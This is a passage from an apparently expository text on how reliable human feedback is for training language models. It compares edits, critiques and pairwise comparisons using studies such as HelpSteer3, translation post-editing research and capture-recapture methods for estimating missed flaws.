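For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia split the work between two groups of annotators:

1. Three to five annotators wrote feedback on each answer, starting with a verdict that ranged from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful".
2. The researchers kept the three pieces of feedback whose verdicts agreed most.
3. They set aside answers that most annotators had called perfectly helpful, which left nothing to improve, or not helpful, which needed a complete rewrite.
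4. A separate group of annotators edited the remaining answers to carry out the feedback.
5. Each editor wrote a summary of the changes.

The summary restores some of the reasoning that an edit leaves out. The researchers also needed it because they had not recorded which comments each editor had used. They had a language model compare the summary with each piece of feedback, and dropped any feedback that the summary didn't address. This check relies on the editor's own account, so it can't detect a repair that the editor mentioned but made badly.

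The third step limits what a model can learn from the data. Nearly all of the 14,461 edited answers in the final collection were good enough to keep but flawed enough to need work. Most answers with a hopeless approach never reached an editor, although a model might have learned the most about planning from them.

### Bad edits

Early in the project, editors often ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Wang and colleagues call these "bad edits". Annotators later reworked the tasks, so 3,274 answers have both a bad edit and a good one that followed the feedback. The table shows the average change in length, in characters.

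| | Bad edits | Good edits |
|---|---|---|
| General requests | −97.8 | +42.1 |
| Science and technology | −217.0 | −4.9 |
| All | −122.1 | +32.5 |

The researchers think this happened because deleting is easier than writing. They also inspected a sample of the disagreements and found that the feedback writers were right much more often than the editors. They suspect that editors avoided noticing faults that would have taken a lot of work to fix, whereas feedback writers could point them out with little effort.

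This is plausible, but nobody tested it. The bad edits removed about 7% of the text on average, and length alone doesn't show whether an editor cut padding or substance. Length changes also varied widely (a standard deviation of about 800 characters), so many bad edits must have made the answer longer. Editors do write more when the task calls for it. In the final data, edits to coding answers added 782 characters on average, probably as comments, explanations and code for unusual cases. The instructions had encouraged feedback on whether code had enough comments.

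One published example shows that a bad edit isn't always worse than a good one. The request was just "Tourism marriage", and the answer described destination weddings in eight numbered points. Only one of the three pieces of feedback contained a criticism, that the point about "unique experiences" was generic and unnecessary. The good edit deleted that point and changed nothing else. The bad edit also deleted it, along with a point about the local economy, and added advice that prices may be higher in popular places and that couples can avoid paperwork by marrying legally at home and holding a symbolic ceremony abroad. The result was longer than the original and arguably more useful.

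Wang and colleagues had a good reason to reject edits that went beyond the feedback, since they wanted to train a model to follow feedback. But this rule meant that editors couldn't fix anything the critics had missed.

### Ignored suggestions and new errors

Lan and colleagues had people and GPT-4 revise answers in response to feedback. On translation, summaries, chat and similar tasks, people's corrections scored 6.6 out of 10 and GPT-4's scored 7.7. The researchers write that people usually did not follow the suggestions and introduced additional errors. After talking to the annotators, they attributed this mainly to tasks that required specialist knowledge the annotators lacked. The table breaks down the failures of each.

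| Failure | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Does not follow the feedback well | 29.4% | 23.5% |
| Improves the answer, but less than the reference correction | 36.9% | 43.8% |
| Contains errors | 25.0% | 21.6% |
| Other | 8.8% | 11.1% |

"Usually" is too strong, because ignored feedback accounts for less than a third of people's failures. Their most common failure was a real improvement that fell short of the reference. The percentages imply at least 160 failures for people and 162 for GPT-4. If those are the true totals, people ignored the feedback 47 times in a test of 200 corrections and GPT-4 did so 38 times, a difference that could easily be chance. The error category covers any error in the revised answer, so it may include old ones the editor failed to remove.

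As with the critiques, GPT-4 graded against references it had drafted itself, only about half of which people had revised, so the scores probably favour its own corrections. On maths and coding problems, where corrections can be checked against a known answer or with a test program, 75.7% of people's corrections passed, compared with 69.7% of GPT-4's. With 200 problems at most, that lead could be due to chance too, but the results don't suggest that people are worse at correcting answers.

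### Anchoring on the draft

People who start from an existing value or text tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts inevitably influenced their annotators on open-ended tasks such as chat. The best measurements come from translation, where professionals often correct a machine's output, called post-editing, instead of translating from scratch.

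Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared translations made in both ways. One of the measures was variety of vocabulary:

type-token ratio = number of different words / total number of words

The table shows how far the ratio fell below that of translations from scratch.

| Texts | Raw machine output | After post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| News, English to German | −3.6% | −1.8% |
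| News, Spanish to German | −5.9% | −1.3% (not significant) |
| Subtitles, English to German | −10.9% | −3.9% |
| Subtitles, English to French | −6.0% | −1.2% |
| News, Chinese to English | −7.0% | −4.8% |

Editors always restored some of the lost variety, but never all of it. Particular features of the draft also carried over into the finished text. For the subtitles, neural translation systems used a less varied vocabulary than the older statistical ones, and the same was true of the edited versions. In German, vocabulary variety was 4.2% lower than in translations from scratch when editors worked from neural output, and 3.5% lower when they worked from statistical output. In French, the differences were 1.9% and 0.7%.

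Some of the gap has other causes. In the first five rows, editors stayed close to the draft partly because they were told to make as few changes as possible, which is called light post-editing. The people who translated subtitles from scratch may have been volunteers, while the editors were professionals. The news texts in the first three rows were originally Czech, and the translators who worked from scratch used the Czech version. None of these problems affects the Chinese news, where professionals did both jobs, the texts were originally Chinese, and editors could change as much as they liked. The editors' vocabulary was still 4.8% less varied.

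Staying close to a draft does no harm when the draft is good. Toral cites several studies in which post-edited translations contained no more errors than translations from scratch, or fewer. In a 2009 study by Fiederer and O'Brien, people rated post-edited passages of a software manual higher for accuracy, but rated passages translated from scratch higher for style. Of their favourites, 63% were translations from scratch. In a 2017 study, neither translation students nor a computer program could tell the two kinds apart. Editors seem to correct errors well while keeping much of the draft's wording.

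Translation can't show whether a fault in the plan of an answer survives editing, because the source text dictates the plan. The study of trained writers comes closer. Eight writers first edited 200 paragraphs by AI models, making about eight changes to each and describing every problem in their own words. From their descriptions, the researchers derived seven categories:

- clichés
- redundant exposition
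- purple prose
- poor sentence structure
- lack of specific detail
- awkward wording
- inconsistent tense

In the main study, writers made 8,035 edits and assigned all but 10 to one of these seven categories. None of the categories is meant for a paragraph that takes the wrong approach or makes its points in the wrong order.

This fits the idea that editors fix sentences and leave the overall plan alone, but the study's design encouraged local repairs, because writers had to highlight a passage, rewrite it and choose a category. The paragraphs also averaged only 205 words, so most had little structure to get wrong. The writers did more than swap words, though, since edits for lack of detail usually added material.

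In a small example published by Saunders and colleagues, the editor of a Minecraft summary kept the original plan. The editor added a mention of the video game but left in the remarks about the king and the narrator, though the task was only to describe the setting. Both edits of the "Tourism marriage" answer likewise kept the assumption that the user wanted to know about destination weddings, although one annotator had noted that the request was unclear.

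Models can learn to stay close to the draft too. Nvidia's human editors kept most of the original wording, and the first model trained on their edits returned about 30% of answers unchanged, even when the feedback named clear improvements. The researchers suspect copying was an easy way for the model to match most of each human edit. Further training with examples of good and unsatisfactory edits stopped the copying.

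There is therefore good evidence that editors keep a draft's wording, but mostly indirect evidence that they keep its plan. Still, repairing a plan means rewriting much of the answer, and Nvidia's editors apparently avoided that kind of work.

### What an untouched sentence means

Researchers often treat text that an editor left alone as correct. *DivEMT* (2022), a study of post-editing from English into six languages, counts the machine-translated sentences that translators did not change and labels them "error-less". This count depends on the translators' diligence as well as the quality of the translation.

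An editor may leave a sentence unchanged after checking it or only skimming it, or because the fault seemed too small or too hard to fix. For Nvidia's good edits, the editors were supposed to change only what the feedback mentioned, so an unchanged sentence doesn't show what they thought of it.

The more errors an editor catches, the more likely it is that an untouched sentence is true. Suppose an answer has 100 sentences, 10 of them false, and the editor never changes a true one.

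| Share of false sentences the editor catches | Untouched sentences | False sentences among them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| 30% | 97 | 7 (7.2%) |
| 90% | 91 | 1 (1.1%) |

Human critics found roughly 30% of the planted errors in the experiments on summaries and medical papers. If editors do no better, a sentence they left unchanged is only slightly more trustworthy than one that nobody has read. Comparing the edited answer with the original doesn't reveal the errors the editor missed, because they appear in both.

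Developers could ask editors to confirm each factual claim they have checked, though this would take more time per answer. A log of the edits provides some of the same information without the extra time. The software in the study of trained writers logged every change in order and let writers undo changes, so if a writer changed a sentence and then restored it, the log would show that they had at least considered it. Developers could also plant a few errors in the drafts to see how many of them editors catch.

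### When an edit is the better signal

Lan and colleagues distinguish complex errors from subtle ones. Complex errors, such as a mistake in reasoning, are hard to correct even when they are easy to criticise. Subtle errors, such as a slightly wrong tone, are hard to criticise but usually easier to correct. Subtle errors made up 9% of the errors in low-quality answers and 48% in high-quality ones, so edits may become more useful as models improve. But subtle errors are hard to criticise partly because they are hard to notice, and editing doesn't help annotators notice them.

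Style is the clearest case for editing an answer instead of critiquing it. In the pilot for *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, writers took four to six minutes to edit and label a paragraph, making about eight rewrites. They would probably have needed much longer to explain in prose what was wrong with each phrase and what would sound better. The labels preserved at least the general reason for each change.

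An edit is also better than a critique when someone can test the result. If a corrected program passes tests that the original failed, the repair worked, whatever the editor's reasons were. With a critique of the same program, someone would have to judge whether it was right.

Edits can also make comparisons less ambiguous, because an edited answer differs from its original only where the annotator changed it. Developers can pair the two and treat the edited version as better, as proposed in the study of trained writers, provided that the edit improved the answer. The writers in that study scored each paragraph before and after editing, which is a partial check on whether it improved, although they were grading their own work.

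A critique is better than an edit when the annotator knows that something is wrong but doesn't know the right answer, or when the fix would be long. If an answer misreads the request, an annotator can point that out in one sentence, while an editor would have to write a new answer and may be tempted to polish the old one instead.

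## How far two critics find the same flaws

Because one annotator misses so much, developers often have several people criticise the same answer. Sometimes these critics contradict each other. If one says a date is wrong and another says it is right, at least one of them is mistaken. Perhaps more often, each critic reports only some of the flaws. In the earlier example of an answer with five flaws, one critic might report the wrong date and a clumsy sentence, and another the arithmetic error and the missing safety warning. Their critiques don't overlap, but every comment is true, so anyone revising the answer should follow both.

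When only one of two critics mentions a flaw, it is hard to tell whether the other missed it or disagrees that it is a flaw, because critics rarely list what they checked and found to be fine. If one critic calls a date wrong and the other doesn't mention it, the second may have judged the date correct or never checked it. The simplest way to find out is to show critics each other's comments and ask whether those comments are right.

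### Reviewers of the same paper

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim and colleagues had scientists judge individual criticisms and also measured how much reviews of the same paper overlap. They counted two criticisms as similar if both made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. Two reviewers who object that a figure lacks error bars make similar criticisms, even if they cite different evidence. If one objects to the figure's colours instead, the criticisms concern the same figure but are not similar.

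Only 25.8% of a human reviewer's criticisms had a similar one in another human's review. Another 18% were about something the other reviewer also criticised, but for a different reason. The remaining 56% were about parts of the paper the other reviewer had not criticised. The researchers didn't count contradictions separately, but reviewers who criticise different parts of a paper mostly add to each other's criticisms.

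Kim and colleagues also report that similar criticisms made up 3.1% of pairs from two human reviewers and 21.0% of pairs from two AI models, but their detailed results give 3.4% and 20.9%. The 3.1% seems to be a mistake, since it covers only pairs with the same criticism but different evidence.

These percentages are much lower than 25.8% because they are shares of all possible pairs of criticisms. If two reviewers write eight criticisms each and have two in common, they share a quarter of their criticisms, but only two of the 64 possible pairs match, or 3.1%. If they write four each and have one in common, they still share a quarter, but one of the 16 possible pairs matches, or 6.3%. The share of matching pairs thus falls as reviews get longer, and the human reviews were about twice as long as the AI reviews.

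The AI models overlapped more than people did, but not six times as much in any sense that matters to an author. The average review lengths imply about 2.6 matching pairs of criticisms between two human reviews and about 3.7 between two AI reviews. If no criticism matched more than one other, those pairs would cover 30% of a human review and 88% of an AI review, a threefold difference. The models' shared prompt and limit of five criticisms may explain some of the difference, since human reviewers also listed small points that others were unlikely to mention.

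The human figure of 3.4% is also uncertain. The researchers used a language model, GPT-5.4, to classify which criticisms were similar, then corrected the results for its error rate on 164 hand-labelled pairs. It had wrongly matched 3 of the 94 dissimilar pairs. Real matches between humans were rare, so even with this low error rate, the correction removed more than 40% of the apparent matches. The estimate's uncertainty range is 0 to 7.7%. None of the hand-labelled pairs compared two human criticisms.

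Studies of software testing found similar results without an AI judge. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, four evaluators separately analysed the same four videos of people trying out a system and found 93 problems in total. All four noticed 20% of the problems, and 46% were noticed by only one. Each evaluator then picked the ten most severe problems from the complete list. No problem was on all four lists, and 11 were on more than one. Four of those 11 were problems that at least half of the evaluators had missed in their own analysis. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, reports such differences among both novice and experienced evaluators, and for both cosmetic and severe problems.

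### Agreement on a named flaw

People agree more when someone tells them which flaw to look for. McAleese and colleagues had several raters answer the same questions about critiques of code with planted bugs. The raters agreed significantly more on whether a critique named a particular known bug than on whether it contained nitpicks, covered every serious problem or was better overall than another critique.

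Raters could answer the question about the known bug just by reading its description and looking for it in the critique. To judge completeness, they had to know every serious problem in the code, which meant looking for the problems themselves. Two raters can therefore disagree about whether a critique is complete only because one of them overlooked a bug that the critique also missed.

Critics can also directly contradict each other about a specific criticism. When two of the scientists recruited by Kim and colleagues judged the same criticism, they agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, so they disagreed in about one case in seven. Most of the criticisms were correct, so two people giving random verdicts in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.28. The researchers prefer another agreement statistic,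 which is less sensitive to lopsided data and comes to 0.82.

### What several critics find together

If critics mostly report different flaws, several of them should find many more than one does. Suppose each critic has the same probability *p* of finding a flaw, and that one critic's success doesn't affect another's. The probability that at least one of *k* critics finds it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

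Annotators working alone found 27% of the hidden flaws in summaries. At that rate (*p* = 0.27), at least one of five independent critics would find a given flaw 1 − 0.73⁵ = 79% of the time. The table shows how many of the five would report it.

| Critics who report the flaw | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 21% |
| Exactly one | 38% |
| Two | 28% |
| Three or more | 13% |

In almost half of the cases where any critic finds the flaw (38 of 79), only one does. Majority voting is therefore a poor way to combine critiques. A developer who kept only the flaws that at least three of the five critics reported would catch 13% of the flaws, less than half of what a single critic finds.

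### Keeping only the annotators who agree

Developers often discard annotators who disagree with the rest. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues at Nvidia kept only the three annotators per answer whose verdicts agreed most, after finding that outliers in early feedback tended to be mistaken. Their example is an annotator who calls an answer slightly helpful when four others call it perfectly helpful. That annotator may have been careless or misunderstood the request, but could also be the only one who noticed a serious error.

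Suppose five annotators review an answer with one serious flaw, and each has a 27% chance of noticing it. Those who notice it call the answer slightly helpful, and the others call it perfectly helpful. If only one or two annotators notice the flaw, at least three of the others agree completely, so the filter keeps three of them and leaves the flaw out of the feedback. The flaw is reported only if at least three annotators notice it, which happens 13% of the time. If three annotators were chosen at random instead, at least one would report it 61% of the time.

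This is a worst case. Real verdicts vary for many reasons, and with only three annotators the filter removes nobody. It also ignores the content of the comments, so an annotator who notes a small flaw but still rates the answer perfectly helpful does not become an outlier for it. The filter is therefore most likely to remove reports of flaws serious enough to change a verdict.

When even the three closest verdicts on an answer were far apart, the Nvidia researchers left that answer out of the data for training a feedback model. They reasoned that at least one annotator had probably overlooked or misunderstood something important. They also kept three pieces of feedback instead of one because different people may notice different problems.

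They may well be right that outliers are usually mistaken, but the filter could still discard many valid objections. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers have a serious flaw, and each of five annotators has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound answer. Exactly one annotator would object to each of about 38 flawed answers and 183 sound ones. More than four in five of these lone objections would be mistaken, but discarding them all would lose almost half of the 79 flaws that anyone had noticed.

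Developers could have a second person check lone objections instead of discarding them. That should take less work than another full critique, because the checker already knows where to look. Kim and colleagues provide some evidence that such objections are worth checking. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26% were unlike any in the human reviews of the same paper. The scientists judged 81.8% of these to be correct, compared with 84.4% of the criticisms that a human had also made, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated a smaller share of the correct ones as highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%). However, another AI model may have made some of the same criticisms, so they may not all be lone objections.

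### Shared blind spots

Five critics find 79% of flaws only if every flaw is equally hard to find and critics succeed or fail independently. Real critics tend to notice the same obvious errors and lack the same knowledge. In each of the three invented sets of flaws in the table, a single critic finds 27% on average, but additional critics help much less when some flaws are hard for everyone to find.

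| Number of critics | Every flaw has a 27% chance of being found | A fifth of flaws have a 95% chance, the rest 10% | 60% of flaws have a 45% chance, the rest none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 47% | 35% | 42% |
| 5 | 79% | 53% | 57% |
| 10 | 96% | 72% | 60% |

In the last column, no number of critics can find more than 60% of the flaws. For example, critics could all miss a flaw in an answer about bleach if none of them knows that bleach can release toxic gas. Hiring more critics with the same background wouldn't help, but hiring a chemist might.

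Real flaws do differ this much in how easy they are to notice. Of the problems on the list, 46% were noticed by only one of the four usability evaluators and 20% by all four. If the evaluators had been equally likely to notice every problem, and 46% had still been noticed by only one of them, all four would have noticed about 2%. Some problems must therefore have been obvious to everyone and others hard to see. Severity accounts for part of the difference. *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) reports that 41% of the severe problems were noticed by all four evaluators and 22% by only one.

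The stem-cell report is a more extreme case. Its 260 readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies on average, and none of them noticed the impossible heart-failure grade. If each reader had independently had a 4.7% chance of noticing it, the probability that all 260 would miss it would be about 4 in a million.

Extra critics have also helped less than the formula for independent critics predicts. El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, cite an experiment on software inspection, in which people read code or design documents to find defects. Two inspectors found significantly more defects than one, but four found little more than two. If two inspectors find 57% of the defects, four independent ones should find 82%. Shared blind spots could explain the small gain, although inspectors may also have tried less hard in larger teams.

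AI reviewers show the same pattern. A single model raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as another human did. If three models did this independently at that rate, they would raise 61% between them, but the three models raised only 46.3%. Commenting on the AI reviews, the scientists complained 28 times that the models repeated each other. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers with different expertise covered more of a paper and repeated each other less. Developers who can hire only a few critics should therefore choose people who know different things.

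### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two critics can also help estimate how many flaws both missed. The method, capture-recapture, comes from biology. Researchers catch, mark and release some animals, then catch a second batch. If many in the second batch have marks, the population is probably small.

Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, applied this reasoning to two proofreaders. Suppose a text contains *N* errors. One proofreader notices each error with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*, independently of each other. Then the first should find about *Np* errors, the second about *Nq*, and both should find the same *Npq*. Writing *n*₁, *n*₂ and *m* for the numbers they actually find, the unknown probabilities cancel out:

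*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

We can estimate how many flaws two critics both missed from how many they both found. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, calls this a conjuring trick, and it does seem to count errors that nobody has seen. Suppose critic A finds six flaws in an answer, critic B finds four, and two of these are the same. B found two of A's six flaws, or a third. If B found a third of all the flaws, B's four imply a total of 12. The two critics found eight different flaws between them, so about four remain.

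Software engineers have used the method since 1992, according to Thelin and colleagues (2004) in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. An organisation sets a minimum share of defects that an inspection should find, and repeats the inspection if the estimated share is lower. Finding eight of an estimated 12 flaws, or 67%, would meet a minimum of 57%, the average that El Emam and Laitenberger quote for software inspections, but not a minimum of 70%.

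The estimate is fragile when the numbers are small. With one shared flaw instead of two, the example would give 24 flaws, and with three it would give 8. With no shared flaws, the formula divides by zero. A corrected version avoids this:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1) × (*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

This gives about 11 flaws in the example. El Emam and Laitenberger compared six methods in simulated two-person inspections. They judged this version the best for deciding whether to inspect again, and better than never inspecting again.

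A more serious problem is that flaws differ in difficulty. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions that assume a single fixed chance of detection can be extremely misleading if some misprints are easier to spot than others. The simulations by El Emam and Laitenberger show how large the error can be. Each simulated document had 30 defects. In the settings shown here, two equally capable inspectors each had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The estimates are medians from the original formula.

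| Defects in the document | Found by at least one inspector, on average | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 28 | 29 |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | 20 | 21 |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | 12 | 13 |

The estimate is about one remaining defect in every row, but 18 actually remain in the last row. Both inspectors find nearly all the easy defects, and the formula gives a low estimate when their findings overlap this much. Two annotators who report the same typos and the same wrong date would likewise give false reassurance about an answer with subtle errors.

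Real inspections show a similar bias. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* reports that with fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

False alarms, by contrast, raise the estimate, because they add to each critic's count but rarely to the overlap. If one of the flaws that only A reported and one that only B reported were imaginary, the estimate in the example should have been 7.5 instead of 12. The estimate will also be too high if critics divide the work, with one checking facts and the other style, for instance, because they will share few flaws however thorough they are. Developers who use the method on critiques should therefore have critics look for the same kinds of flaws, remove false alarms before counting, and even then treat the result as a minimum.

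## Critiques and comparisons in agreement, accuracy and cost

Developers can make feedback more reliable by paying for more critics. They can also ask annotators for something other than a critique, most obviously a pairwise comparison. Most published figures on the two formats come from separate studies with different texts and different people, so they can't show which format is better. A few studies have tried both on the same texts.

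### The same translators in three formats

Song and colleagues had professional translators judge machine translations of news articles in three ways:

- marking the errors in one translation at a time
- marking the errors in two translations of the same text, side by side
- ranking two translations side by side without marking any errors

Eight translators worked on Chinese to English and ten on English to German. The same three people judged each translation in all three formats, so the results can't be due to some annotators being stricter than others. The researchers paired systems of similar quality, which made the choices hard.

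Every judgement was converted into a verdict that one translation was better or that the two were tied, so that agreement could be compared. When translators marked errors, the translation with fewer penalty points counted as better. Most major errors added five points and most minor ones added one. The table shows alpha, the agreement statistic.

| | Errors marked one translation at a time | Errors marked side by side | Ranking only |
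|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Agreement was low in every format. It was highest in both languages when the experts marked errors with both translations in view, but only the German gain was large, and the researchers acknowledge that neither side-by-side format significantly raised agreement among these experts. The Chinese figures exclude one translator who marked far more errors than the others.

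In these results, seeing both texts seems to help people agree, and looking for errors seems to help further. The usual argument for comparisons is that people agree more when they don't have to find flaws, but if that were the main advantage of comparisons, ranking alone should have done best. Song and colleagues suggest that translators who only rank have to weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and each does so differently.

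Ranking also worked worse on longer passages. In the shortest third of the German passages, agreement was 0.31 for ranking and 0.19 for marking one translation at a time. In the longest third, which averaged 129 words, it was 0.16 for ranking and 0.23 for marking. Each third contained only about 35 passages, so these figures are noisy. But many chatbot answers are much longer than 129 words, and ranking alone may be least reliable for those.

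The clearest benefit of the side-by-side format was consistency. A translator who marks a faulty phrase in one translation should also mark it if it appears in the other. Song and colleagues took errors marked in wording shared by two translations and calculated how often the same translator had marked the same passage in both.

| | Marked one translation at a time | Marked side by side |
|---|---|---|
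| Chinese to English, translations shown together | 27% | 68% |
| English to German, translations shown together | 45% | 79% |
| Chinese to English, translations not shown together | 27% | 47% |
| English to German, translations not shown together | 46% | 64% |

The last two rows compare translations that the translators never saw next to each other, even in the side-by-side format. Consistency rose for these too, by about half as much. The researchers think comparing translations sharpened the translators' standards in general. But they collected the one-at-a-time marks in 2023 and the side-by-side marks in 2024, so the translators may simply have had more practice by then.

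In Chinese to English, translators also marked more major accuracy errors when they saw two translations side by side. Some of these were errors they had previously labelled as terminology or style. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked the first time. If a minister resigns in one translation and is dismissed in the other, the reader knows to check that detail because at least one translation must be wrong.

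Seeing a second translation doesn't seem to have made translators more thorough overall. The average translator from Chinese marked about 2,940 errors when working on one translation at a time and about 2,640 when seeing two side by side. So translators marked more accuracy errors side by side, but fewer errors of other kinds. In German, the mix of errors hardly changed.

Ranking was good enough for developers who only want to know which of two systems is better. All three formats produced the same order for all five pairs of Chinese-to-English systems and for four of the five English-to-German pairs. Ranking reversed the order of the remaining pair, but the difference was not significant. Song and colleagues estimate that ranking costs about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time.

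### How separate critiques create false preferences

Inconsistent marking matters when a developer uses separate critiques to decide which of two answers is better. Suppose both answers contain the same flaw, and a critic notices it with probability *p* each time. If the two attempts are independent, the critic reports the flaw in only one of the answers with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*)

Annotators working alone found 27% of the hidden flaws in summaries. At that rate, the possible outcomes are:

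| The critic reports the shared flaw in | Probability |
|---|---|
| Neither answer | 53.3% |
| Only one answer | 39.4% |
| Both answers | 7.3% |

Two equally flawed answers would therefore look different 39% of the time. A moderately better critic would produce more of these false preferences, which peak at 50% when the critic notices half of all flaws. They fall to 18% only when the critic notices 90%.

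Several shared flaws can hide a real difference. Suppose both answers have the same five flaws, answer B has a sixth, and all six are equally serious. The critic again notices 27% of the flaws, and the developer prefers the answer with fewer reported flaws. The last column assumes that a critic who sees both answers together and notices a shared flaw reports it in both.

| Verdict | Separate critiques | Side-by-side critiques |
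|---|---|---|
| B is worse (correct) | 43.5% | 27% |
| A is worse (wrong) | 30.0% | 0% |
| Tie | 26.5% | 73% |

Separate critiques favour the right answer more often than side-by-side critiques do, but mostly by luck, and when they favour one answer, it is the wrong one about two times in five. Side-by-side critiques usually end in a tie, which at least shows the developer that the critic found no difference.

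When the same critic reviews two responses, the errors they miss are not fully independent. A critic who doesn't know that a claim is false will miss it in both, which creates no false preference. But critics can also catch an error in one response and miss it in the other. In the translation study, translators working on one translation at a time usually marked a shared passage in only one of the two. In Chinese, they marked shared passages consistently in only 27% of cases. The figures somewhat exaggerate the inconsistency, because highlights had to cover exactly the same words to count as consistent, and a phrase can be wrong in one sentence but fine in another.

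The number of ties supports the same conclusion. The paired systems were similar in quality, yet translators working from Chinese gave both translations the same score only 7% of the time when they marked them separately. They produced ties 17% of the time when marking the translations side by side and 19% when ranking them.

Ratings of single answers can also conflict with pairwise judgements. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had some people rate chatbot answers from 1 to 7 and others compare the same answers in pairs. Across 500 pairs, the preference implied by the ratings matched the direct comparison only 41% of the time. In 45% of cases, one format gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% the two formats favoured opposite answers. In one example, the people comparing answers liked one for being dense with information, while those rating it marked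 it down for the same reason.

Different people did the two tasks, so the format doesn't account for all of this disagreement. Even among people who compared pairs, one annotator's choice matched the majority of three others only 63% of the time, counting half a match when only the annotator or only the majority called a tie.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having the same 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in both formats. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all experts put the paintings in the same order. It was 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. Comparisons were also better at separating paintings that the experts, after discussion, had sorted into high, medium and low quality (92% against 86%). The experts had made far more comparisons than ratings, but comparisons kept their advantage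 when the researchers evened out the numbers. However, comparisons can't show whether the best painting in a set is any good, so Zhao and colleagues recommend setting the scale with ratings that the experts agree on.

The paintings study concerns taste, and its participants did not have to name faults. It supports the idea that seeing two items together makes judgements more consistent, but this gives comparisons an advantage over ratings or critiques only when annotators would otherwise see one item at a time. The translators who marked errors with the items side by side had the same advantage.

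### Marking passages or just picking the better answer

CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, tested a light form of critique on long chatbot answers. Four annotators each read a request, a source document and two answers from a small language model. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a prepared list, and then chose the better answer. On average they highlighted about five passages per answer, nearly all of which they disliked.

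Choosing an answer, highlighting passages and ticking reasons took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. The researchers explain that annotators have to read both answers carefully and work out what they think in either case. The difference is still surprisingly small, since annotators highlighted about ten passages per pair and ticked almost four reasons for each, which leaves about 3.5 extra seconds per passage. Highlighting may have replaced some of the deliberation needed to choose unaided, or annotators may have read less carefully when they had more to do.

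All four annotators worked on the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which answer was better (a kappa of 0.47) but hardly agreed at all on exact passages and reasons. The researchers don't take the low agreement on passages and reasons as a sign of real disagreement, since nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault. The highlights also averaged about 80 words, so two people who objected to the same sentence could easily have marked different passages. The annotators chose the better answer after highlighting, so the kappa of 0.47 can't show how well annotators agree when they only choose.

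CH-Wang and colleagues then tested which kind of feedback was more useful for training. The language model rewrote each disliked passage in response to the annotator's reasons, one passage at a time. The researchers trained copies of the model to prefer the rewritten versions, and another copy on the annotators' choices between the two original answers. Four people then compared these models' answers to 40 new requests. The table shows Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one competitor beats another.

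| Training data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1383 |
| Choices between two answers | 1465 |
| Answers with only the first disliked passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Answers with all disliked passages rewritten | 1612 |
| Every step of the rewriting | 1634 |

A lead of 169 points means the model trained on every step should beat the one trained on choices 73% of the time. But the ratings are based on only 263 human comparisons, and the 95% interval for that lead runs from 4 to 247 points, so the true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 81%. Given their intervals, the other two models trained on rewrites may have been as good as the best one.

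An automatic judge that made 2,898 comparisons on 138 requests found a larger and more certain lead (253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291), but this measures an AI model's preferences rather than people's. The larger number of training examples can't explain the lead, because a model trained on a set of steps cut to no more than the size of the other data sets still reached 1620 with human judges.

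The contribution of the human highlights is less clear. The model did all the rewriting, and it might have improved its answers without human help. The researchers say they have not yet tried highlights written by a model. Their result therefore supports training on targeted revisions but doesn't establish that human critiques are better training data than human choices.

### What a correct choice shows

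Annotators can agree with each other and still be wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers need pairs in which they know the better answer, and they also have to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose that only one of two answers has a serious flaw. If an annotator notices it with probability *p* and otherwise guesses, the share of correct choices is

*p* + (1 − *p*)/2 = (1 + *p*)/2

An annotator who notices 27% of such flaws will choose correctly 64% of the time. Both figures measure the same ability, though the second sounds much better. To choose correctly 90% of the time, the annotator would have to notice 80% of the flaws. A developer therefore can't conclude that annotators are better at comparisons just because they choose correctly more often than they notice flaws.

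*JudgmentBench* (2026) directly compares pairwise choices with scores on a rubric, a list of criteria that annotators apply to one answer at a time. The answers varied in quality, with grades such as excellent and good. Annotators identified the order of these grades more accurately by comparing answers than by scoring them, and took less than half the time.

However, about 66% of the annotators' advantage over chance was associated with the length of the answers. An annotator who just preferred longer answers would have done fairly well. That preference isn't necessarily a bias, since a longer answer may be better because it covers more. But a correct choice based on length doesn't show that the annotator could find what was wrong with the shorter answer.

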